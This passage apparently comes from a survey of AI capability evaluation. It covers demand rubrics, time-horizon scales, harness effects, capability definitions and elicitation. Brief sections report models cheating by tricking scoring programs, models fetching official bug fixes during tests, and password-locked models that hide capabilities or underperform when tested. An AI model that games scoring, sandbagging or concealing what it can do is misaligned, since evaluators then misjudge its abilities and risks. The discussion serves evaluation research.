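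The method starts with 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one kind of demand from 0 to 5+, with sample items for each level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences or everyday life. The last two cover features that make an item harder without requiring more of any particular capability. *Volume* is how long a competent person would need to complete the item, and *atypicality* is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, in tests or online. A separate percentage, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess is wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

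One of their examples is a well-known children's puzzle. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but it is level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

The levels are based on human performance. Roughly, an item belongs at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would almost always include someone who gets it right, but a group of 100 often wouldn't. The larger group is 10,000 people for level 4 and 100,000 for level 5. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to the stages of education from primary school to graduate study.

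Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate each instance on all 18 scales. This produced 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 instances on one scale. At that pace, they would have needed about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce all the ratings.

Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 instances and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Before the discussion, the authors' agreement with one another averaged 0.83. Some of GPT-4o's ratings were still odd. For example, it rated a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for knowledge of applied science, while the authors rated it at 0.

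Agreement between raters shows that the rubrics are clear enough to apply consistently, but not that the levels are right. Zhou and colleagues accept that there is no ground truth for the levels. The better test is whether the levels predict which items a model will fail.

### What benchmarks demand

The ratings can reveal problems with a benchmark before any model takes it. Its items may require capabilities other than the one it is meant to measure, or cover only a narrow range of levels. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly every other scale. They also found that three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range that the tests would miss many differences between models.

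This helps to explain why people can disagree about whether the same model "can reason". The supplement to the *Nature* paper describes a small model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. It scored near the maximum on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. The easy half mostly demands reasoning at level 3, with some items at level 4, and the hard half has many more at level 4. Zhou and colleagues point out that the model's success rate falls fastest in this range, so a modest rise in demand made its score fall sharply.

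In other cases, the label misdescribes what the benchmark measures. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one version with numerical answers and another that requires proofs. Its makers attributed models' lower scores on the proofs to weak mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, the proofs require only a little more reasoning but much more skill in written expression. The makers also marked the proofs by a different method. Mixed demands like these could be one reason Desai and colleagues found so little difference between benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge".

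### Ability scores and profiles

The next step is to have a model answer all the items. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues plot the model's success rate at each demand level, leaving out any item that makes a higher demand on another scale. This stops a failure at difficult algebra from counting as a failure of verbal comprehension. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(d − a))),

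where d is the demand level, s is the steepness of the curve and a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. That level is the model's ability score.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability score of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, which means it succeeds on about half of the items at that level, a higher share of easier items and a lower share of harder ones. Its average accuracy on the items behind this score was 62%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the 699 hardest items 500 times would bring the average below 40% without changing the success rate at each level or the ability score. Burden's maze example also showed that average accuracy depends on the mix of items in a test.

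A model's 18 ability scores form its ability profile. Across the 15 models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering were better at logic, quantities, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though only about 300 items tested understanding other minds. In two model families, the largest model scored little better than the second-largest on almost every scale.

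Scores above 5 need more caution because the strongest models still succeed on many of the items at the top level, so the data don't show where their curves cross 50%. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20 and give this assumption half the total weight in the fit. A score of 7 therefore depends partly on the level they chose for zero success.

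### From a profile to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with a toy example that has four capabilities instead of 18. A model has ability scores of (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the model will fail the item because it scores 2 on the second capability and the item demands 4. They also predict that the model would probably succeed if the item demanded only level 1 of that capability.

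The curve gives a rough probability for each demand. With s = 1, the results are:

| Capability | Ability score | Demand level | Chance of meeting the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 88% |

This method is crude, since it gives 73% for the first capability even though the item doesn't require that capability at all. A bigger problem is how to combine the four numbers. If the model has to succeed on all four capabilities independently, its chance of success is the product of the four numbers, about 7%. If only the lowest number matters, it is 12%. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) is 52%, and the ordinary average is 67%. The same profile and item can therefore lead to a confident prediction of failure or a mild prediction of success.

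The supplement to the *Nature* paper tests several rules of this kind on the real data. The rule that best separated successes from failures was between the geometric mean and the ordinary average. But its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average, and Zhou and colleagues got better results by training a predictor.

They trained a predictor for each model. It is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees into a probability, and its only inputs are an item's 18 demand levels and the item's unguessability. For comparison, they also trained two predictors on the text of the questions. One was a fine-tuned Llama model, and the other was a random forest that received an average of numerical codes for the question's words. The demand-level predictor took four seconds to train on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned Llama took 300 hours on a graphics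 processor.

### How good the predictions are

The main measure of accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen item that the model solved than to a randomly chosen item that it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose a predictor gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three items the model solved, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two items it failed. Five of the six pairs of solved and failed items are in the right order (the exception is the pair with 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

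Zhou and colleagues tested the predictors on new items from familiar benchmarks, which is the in-distribution case. They then made the test harder by withholding whole tasks from the training data, and harder again by withholding whole benchmarks. These are the average AUROCs in the preprint, which gives more weight to the more accurate models:

| What the predictor sees | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
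|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Question text, with a fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Average of word codes | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The supplement to the *Nature* version gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the demand levels, so the figures barely changed. (Two of its captions appear to have swapped the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks.)

The rubrics have an advantage over a language model that reads the questions only on new benchmarks. Even there, the average AUROC of 0.747 means that the predictor puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. The AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.826 for GPT-4o but only 0.710 for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It generally fell the most between familiar and new benchmarks for reasoning models, which is unfortunate because today's leading models are of that kind.

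A second measure is calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed success rates. On new benchmarks, the average gap was about 4 percentage points for the demand-level predictor and 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. The Effective Altruism Forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations* describes better calibration as the predictor's more striking advantage, since its lead in AUROC on new tasks is marginal.

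A predictor with good calibration but mediocre ranking suits some uses better than others. A hospital with 20 possible jobs for its model could use the predictor to decide which to test first, but shouldn't use it to decide which patients' questions about drugs the model may answer unsupervised.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions behind the research, says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's results on familiar benchmarks, but the AUROC on new tasks was 0.85. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are right.

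The supplement includes a much simpler predictor than the 18 scales, based only on GPT-4o's rating of how difficult each question seemed, from 1 to 5. Its AUROC was 0.73 on familiar benchmarks and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. This single rating therefore has most of the predictive power of the full set, as expected from Epoch AI's large general component. On new benchmarks, the full set adds only about 0.05 to the AUROC.

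Zhou and colleagues also tested a predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, none of which describes a capability. It still scored 0.74 on familiar benchmarks, but fell to 0.64 on new ones. A predictor that used only the cognitive and knowledge scales scored 0.73 on new benchmarks. The capability scales therefore add information that the other three features lack, and this information is more useful for predicting results on new benchmarks.

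### Where the scales run out

The newest of the 15 models date from the winter of 2024–25, and some are much older. Later models would cluster near the top of the scales, where there are few good items and "5+" covers level 5 and above. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide those items into levels from 5 to 10 and beyond. But a level 10 item, as currently defined, would need a group of ten billion people, which exceeds the world's population.

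The items also cover a narrow range of tasks. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that call for long answers or have several valid ones, because a machine can't mark them reliably. That excludes most summaries and nearly all advice. The collection has few tasks in which a model must act, see what happens and change its plan. The AUROC figures therefore apply to questions with short, checkable answers and may not carry over to, for example, an assistant that books appointments.

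The cognitive scales come largely from human psychology, with some input from research on animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues dropped human abilities that don't fit, such as hearing, but they can't easily add abilities that humans lack. The levels are also based on the assumption that tasks that are hard for people are hard for models. Counting the letters in a word is easy for people, so it would get low ratings, but language models long made mistakes at it because they process text in chunks of several letters.

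Some questions suggest that the scales miss something. The supplement describes questions that GPT-4o answered correctly even though both it and the human raters had put them at the top level. Zhou and colleagues say that either both ratings were wrong or something outside the scales affected the result.

### Capabilities in combination

An ability score is based on test items that demand nothing else at a higher level. Many real tasks make two or three high demands at once, as when a doctor asks for a dose calculation from a long set of notes in Spanish. *Law of the Weakest Link*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests how models perform when capabilities are combined. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each of seven capabilities, including coding, reasoning, Spanish and the use of long documents, and another 100 for each of seven pairs, such as Spanish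 with reasoning. They tested 17 models.

The comparison produced 58 scores for paired capabilities. In 38 cases, the model did worse on the pair than on either capability alone. In the other 20, its score fell between the two but closer to the weaker one. If the capabilities were averaged, a strong one should compensate for a weak one, but these results suggest that it mostly doesn't. In the toy example, the product or the weakest link fits this pattern better than the two means do.

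However, the prompts for pairs of capabilities may have been harder. Zhong and colleagues had no common scale for matching the demands of a problem that requires both Spanish and reasoning with those of one that requires only reasoning. The ADeLe rubrics could provide such a scale. A good experiment would choose items at the same demand levels and vary only whether the demands came separately or together. A random forest can learn how demands interact, but only from combinations that occur often enough in its training data.

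### Intelligence or generality

Researchers disagree about what a general model has that a specialised one lacks, and this affects which scales they choose. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence, because it has no stable definition and scores on intelligence tests don't predict performance on practical tasks like summarising or writing code. These tests include puzzles such as ARC, in which a model infers a rule from coloured grids. The paper keeps only one of the assumptions behind such tests, generality. On this view, a model is general to the extent that it performs a wide range of tasks reliably, and evaluators can measure that directly without a theory of what makes it possible.

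This is a good objection to anyone who treats Epoch AI's general component as a quantity of intelligence inside the model. It is weaker against ADeLe, which doesn't need that concept because each of its 18 scales is judged by its predictions.

The proposal also has a gap, because measuring breadth requires a list of tasks and a weight for each. The weights can decide which model scores highest, as the example with exam and summary tests showed. Success on many tasks is also little help in predicting results on the next one unless something connects them. That connection might be a single ability, many separate abilities or similar training data, and the prediction depends on which it is.

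Generality may also need difficulty scales to make sense. Two models could each solve half of a large test, one by solving the easy half of every subject and the other by solving everything in half of the subjects and nothing in the rest. Most people would call the first model more general, but they could see this pattern only if someone had rated the items for difficulty. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators can properly distinguish generality from capability only after setting capabilities against demands or difficulties.

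### Human working time as a scale

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a single scale: the time a skilled person needs for a task. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times people who know the field. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve like those in ADeLe, with the logarithm of working time as the demand:

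P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the model's 50% time horizon. If h is 60 minutes and b is 0.6, the model would complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Someone who needed a success rate of at least 80% on each task would have to limit the model to tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

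This scale is useful because it has a familiar unit and no fixed maximum. A reader who has never heard of GPQA can understand what an hour's work is. But an hour of translating requires quite different skills from an hour of proving theorems, so a single horizon for both can hide the fact that a model is good at only one of them.

ADeLe separates working time from capability. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it requires no more skill with numbers. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Some of the difficulty of METR's long tasks may likewise come from having more chances to go wrong. If so, a longer horizon partly reflects fewer mistakes per step. That matters to someone who wants to leave a model working overnight, but it isn't evidence that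 the model can do new kinds of work.

The scale also needs long tasks, and METR has few of them. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Adding longer tasks means paying skilled people for days or weeks of work on each.

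Cheating complicates the measurement further. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, fails four, and tricks the scoring program on the other three. The success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the cheating as failure, 43% if they discard those attempts, and 60% if they count them as successes. The 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first two methods and longer under the third. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating, and did not consider them robust. Even if no model cheated, the scale would cover only work that people can finish, because a task that no human can complete has no human working time.

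## Inferring what a model can do from what it did

A doctor asks the hospital's language model to calculate a child's dose from her weight, and the answer is wrong. The doctor asks again, telling the model to write out each step, and the answer is right. The second answer is evidence that the model can do this kind of calculation, so the first error now seems to have come from how the doctor asked.

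A success is more informative than a failure. One genuine success shows a model has a capability, at least for cases like that one. A failure may mean the model lacks the capability, but it may also result from the wording of the prompt, a missing tool, a limit on answer length or a marking error.

Wording alone causes many failures. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares how often models answer a question correctly in every paraphrase, in at least one paraphrase, and on average. The gap between "every" and "at least one" was widest for middling models and still visible for the best ones. Some of this gap may be due to luck, because a model guessing at random among four options would get at least one of five paraphrases right 76% of the time. A success is therefore evidence of a capability only if it is genuine, and "genuine" needs a careful definition.

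### A definition of capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the definition they think most practitioners use. Under this definition, a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the tools and the settings that control how the software picks each word.

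They think this is nearly right but sometimes counts coincidental success as ability. Their example is Kevin, who sorts real Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a batch where the forgeries happen to be worn. Either way, he is reliable on this batch but can't detect forgeries.

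So Harding and Sharadin add a condition, adapted from a long philosophical debate about what people are able to do. A model M can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions B in which the following holds reliably:

*If the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at doing X, then M succeeds at X.*

For short, they say that the model "tries" to do X, without claiming that it has intentions. Their test for trying is whether the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, the answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester writes "plus" instead of "+". If the prompt had begun "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer would still be correct, but it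 would stay at 57 when the numbers changed, because the model would be repeating a number instead of adding.

An evaluator who follows this definition runs many instances under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that fail the test for trying. If the model reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

Discarding outputs is risky because a developer could excuse any embarrassing failure by saying the model wasn't trying. Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to decide in advance how they will test whether the model is trying, and they warn that the evidence is weak when it tries on only a narrow range of instances. An evaluator who discards 95 of 100 outputs and finds four of the other five correct should not report a success rate of 80%. The test is also hard to apply to tasks like translation, where almost any change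 to the input matters.

The phrase "some set of background conditions" also means that success under one set is enough to establish a capability, but no number of failures can rule it out, because there is always another prompt to try. In practice, "the model can't do this" means that it couldn't under the conditions somebody tried, so the strength of the claim depends on what those conditions were.

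### Hard cases

A memorised answer is the easiest case. If a model has seen an exam question in its training data (contamination), it may give the old answer even after the tester changes the numbers, and so fail the test of whether it is trying. Shortcuts are similar. Harding and Sharadin describe BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed that it relied largely on simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. BERT did worse on examples written to make those rules fail.

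But memorisation can be good enough for a particular job. An auction house that sells only vases Kevin has already seen could sensibly employ him. Similarly, a model that has memorised the hospital's list of approved drugs may answer staff questions about them very well. Its capability is specific to that setting, and it will fail on questions about new drugs.

A rare success does not always show that a model can do a task. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks every word at random. It has a minute chance of writing any given proof, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems. A model that does respond to the problem, but succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, is harder to judge. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on a model's chance of solving a problem. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible,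 and above the upper one, the model solves the problem reliably. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts falls between them, and the upper threshold is a matter of choice.

Whether a rare success counts as a capability depends in practice on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. Suppose a model produces a correct proof once in every 1,000 attempts. If a program can check each proof, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, so the model and the checker together are reliable. Without a checker, the user has one correct proof among 999 wrong ones and no way to find it. The budget also limits the number of attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 per problem. For harmful behaviour, Harding and Sharadin accept that a single success in any situation may be reason for concern.

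A model may also depend on tools, such as a calculator that it calls to multiply ten-digit numbers. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and its parameters (the numbers that training sets), so the calculator is a background condition. On this view, the model can multiply when it has a calculator. They add that anything evaluators keep the same in every test might as well count as part of the model, and that a very elaborate harness amounts to a new model. They regard the boundary as largely conventional, so evaluators have to state where they drew it when they report a result. An evaluator could give the same calculator to a much weaker model to find out how much the tool contributes to the result. If the weaker model scores just as well, the evaluator has learned little about the stronger one.

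The last case is a model that can do something but doesn't try. Developers use human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model tries, not how well it does when it tries, since a cleverly worded prompt or a little more training can undo the refusals. If the training worked so well that the model never tried under any prompt, they would want to say that the capability was gone, but the model might still have it under their definition. They suggest adding a requirement that some action leading to X is practically available, meaning that the model has a real chance of producing it. A perfect filter on the outputs, by contrast, removes the capability from the product but leaves it in the model.

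Tendencies other than refusal can also look like incapacity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, even though either might do the arithmetic perfectly. More of a capability always helps, but both too much and too little caution lead to failure here. For tendencies, the researchers therefore replaced the usual S-shaped curve for the chance of success with a hill-shaped one. They wrote easy questions, so that skill would not be the limit, and pushed models from six families towards each extreme. Measures of tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

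### What repeated failures can rule out

Even if no number of failures can prove that a model lacks a capability, failures can limit how often it succeeds under the conditions of the test. Suppose it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

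p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no successes in 100 trials, the 95% upper bound is about 3%, and with none in 1,000 it is about 0.3%. To bring the bound down to one in a million, an evaluator would need three million trials without a success.

This matters because users make many more attempts than testers do. If a behaviour occurs in 0.3% of uses, a test of 100 trials has a 74% chance of missing it (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), but there is a 95% chance that it will appear at least once in 1,000 uses. A developer could therefore run an honest test, find nothing, and learn of the behaviour soon after releasing the model.

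The bound applies only to the mix of conditions the evaluator sampled. A rate of 0.3% might mean that the behaviour appears in three of every thousand attempts at any prompt, or that it always appears on three prompts in a thousand and never on the rest. In the second case, repeating one ordinary prompt 1,000 times would probably reveal nothing. The bound also may not hold for someone trying to misuse the model, because they don't pick prompts at random.

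### How much elicitation adds

A model may fail because of the conditions it is tested under, so evaluators try to improve those conditions before they conclude anything. This is called elicitation, and it means using prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training to bring out a model's best performance. Chain-of-thought prompting, from 2022, was an early example that became standard. The prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which improved results on a variety of tasks without changing the model. Harding and Sharadin contrast it with putting worked examples in the prompt. The examples help the model attempt the right task, while the written reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it attempts that task.

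*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares methods of this kind, including tools, prompting and fine-tuning. Because the methods had improved different tasks, the paper measures each gain by how much more computing power the original training would have needed to achieve the same improvement. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. These figures are estimates from published results on models that are now old, but they show why a test of a bare model can become outdated even if the model itself doesn't change.

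Much of the recent work is about harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 practical work tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by between 5.0 and 9.5 points. The gap for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, was 39.2 points, with scores of 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

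However, Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure chance variation. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. They also ran four of the models on a larger set of about 445 tasks. In eight of those 12 comparisons, they could rule out a difference between harnesses of more than 5 points.

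There were real exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't resume answers that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, while the simplest harness solved 21 and 20. The Qwen result is surprising because Yao and colleagues found that OpenCode was the best harness for that model. Their tasks were different, but it would be rash to call any harness the right one even for a single model.

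Liu and Han also had to discard their early runs, in which the agents could use the web. DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix for the bug in 71% of their attempts. More generous test conditions can produce false successes as well as reveal real ones.

Other measurements vary with the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which covers three models in three harnesses, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly models rank under different harnesses. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, with wide margins of error.

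These results suggest that switching between two well-made coding harnesses usually adds little, while a bad match between model, harness and test can hide most of what a model can do. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day OpenAI launched the model, reports headline scores of 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

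In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is large at every level. These are four of the six:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
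|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The adapter run also cost slightly less, at $23,457 compared with $26,098.

OpenAI had explained the likely cause five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an investigation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had done badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher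 scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest this cause.

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the higher figure is better evidence of what Astra can do. The adapter gives the model its own earlier reasoning and, as far as ARC Prize describes it, no hints about the games. Many of the failures in the Standard harness were therefore caused by the test conditions. But a company whose software discards the reasoning between requests should expect results closer to the lower figure.

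Comparing models is a separate problem. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface, and because a future artificial general intelligence should, in ARC Prize's view, be able to solve the games with that interface. Harding and Sharadin would object that identical conditions can hold back some models more than others, and that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best. But that is also unfair, because one developer may put far more effort than another into finding those conditions.

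Nobody should compare a score from one harness with a score from another. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, used different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. Clearing a level isn't the same as clearing it in few actions, but much of the apparent gap between models may come from the software around them.

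### Testing specially trained versions

Finding out the most a model could do may require training it further. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a LessWrong post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that developers should train versions of each model for particular dangerous tasks, such as designing a biological weapon, and test those versions to avoid underestimating the risk. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and there was limited public evidence that it had followed through.

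Experiments support the argument. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the capability was there when they tried to bring it out without the password. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models trained with a new and more robust method of hiding. An evaluator who had relied on prompts would have reported that those models couldn't write the code. A model may also underperform when it detects that it is being tested.

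OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a version trained on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another trained on hacking challenges. Both performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in these fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another downloadable model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests.

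This is still a negative result, but it is much stronger evidence than a few hundred failed prompts, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods and computing power in 2025. It is less reassuring about later years, since methods improve and OpenAI can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, or less than $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. A developer could afford that for one or two dangerous fields. But each field also needs suitable tasks, expert staff and time before the release, and no developer can train a version for every capability a general-purpose model might have. The case for fine-tuning a model to test it is strongest when the possible harm is severe and outsiders will be able to train the model themselves. It is weaker when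 people can use the model only through a website, though the developer may have specialised versions of its own that nobody has tested.

### Revealing a capability or creating one

A deeper objection is that enough training will teach a model almost anything. If evaluators train a model on thousands of hacking problems and it then solves hacking problems, the training may have created the capability they were looking for. Harding and Sharadin agree that a fine-tuned model is, strictly speaking, a different model. But they think success after very little training is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability.

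Researchers have begun to measure how little training is enough to bring out a capability that a model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* measures the useful information that a model takes from its training examples, and reports that when the capability is already there, a few bits from a single example can unlock much of the model's best performance. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a few such answers are too little information to teach a skill like writing software, so the example must be drawing on something the model had already learned.

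*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) turns this idea into a test with a control group. The evaluator trains a random fraction p of the model's parameters for a fixed number of steps, usually 100, and scores the behaviour. The evaluator then trains all the parameters for the same number of steps and takes the ratio:

R = (score with a fraction p trained) / (score with all parameters trained)

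Suppose the scores are 60 and 75, so R is 0.8. By itself, this might only mean that the behaviour is easy to learn. So the evaluator repeats the procedure on controls, which are models of similar size that probably lack the behaviour. If their ratios are around 0.2, the first model probably had the behaviour already. The weak point is the choice of controls, because the evaluator can't be sure they lack the behaviour.

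How much the distinction matters depends on who is asking. The hospital will use its model as sold, so a capability that appears only after heavy training hardly concerns it. A safety researcher worried about misuse cares more about how much the training costs. If $10,000 of training turns a harmless model into a useful assistant for an attacker, it makes little difference whether the training revealed the capability or created it. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the computing power spent on fine-tuning. Publishing that amount next to the score would give both the hospital and the researcher what they need.

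## Searching for capabilities that no one listed

The methods described so far can test a capability only after someone has named it. The hospital can write a held-out test for every job on its list, rate each job on a set of scales, and try better prompts when the model fails. Suppose the model can also spot a forged prescription from its wording. These methods won't reveal that ability unless someone at the hospital thinks to add it to the list.

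To find unlisted capabilities, someone has to invent tasks while examining the model and follow up on surprising results. People first did this by hand, and researchers have since tried to automate it with language models. Either way, it is hard to know how much the search has missed.

### Exploration by experts

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) note in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* that people usually get to know a new model through trial and error as well as benchmarks. Users learned through trial and error that capable models could miscount the r's in "strawberry" or get confused about whether 0.9 or 0.11 is bigger.

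The best-known exploration of this kind is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft. They tested GPT-4 before its release by making up tasks it was unlikely to have seen, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams. Critics objected that readers saw only selected examples and could not repeat them, because outsiders had no access to the version the team used.

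If a researcher tries 200 prompts and prints the ten best answers, the reader sees ten successes out of ten when the true rate may be 5%. Examples selected this way can't show how often the model succeeds, but they can show that it is able to do something, provided it didn't memorize the answers or get them right by luck. To check this, other people need to change the details of the task and run it again. If they can't, they have to trust the researcher's judgement.

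### How Automated Capability Discovery works

Lu and colleagues automated this kind of exploration with a method called Automated Capability Discovery (ACD). A "scientist" language model proposes tasks and a "subject" model attempts them. The same model can play both roles.

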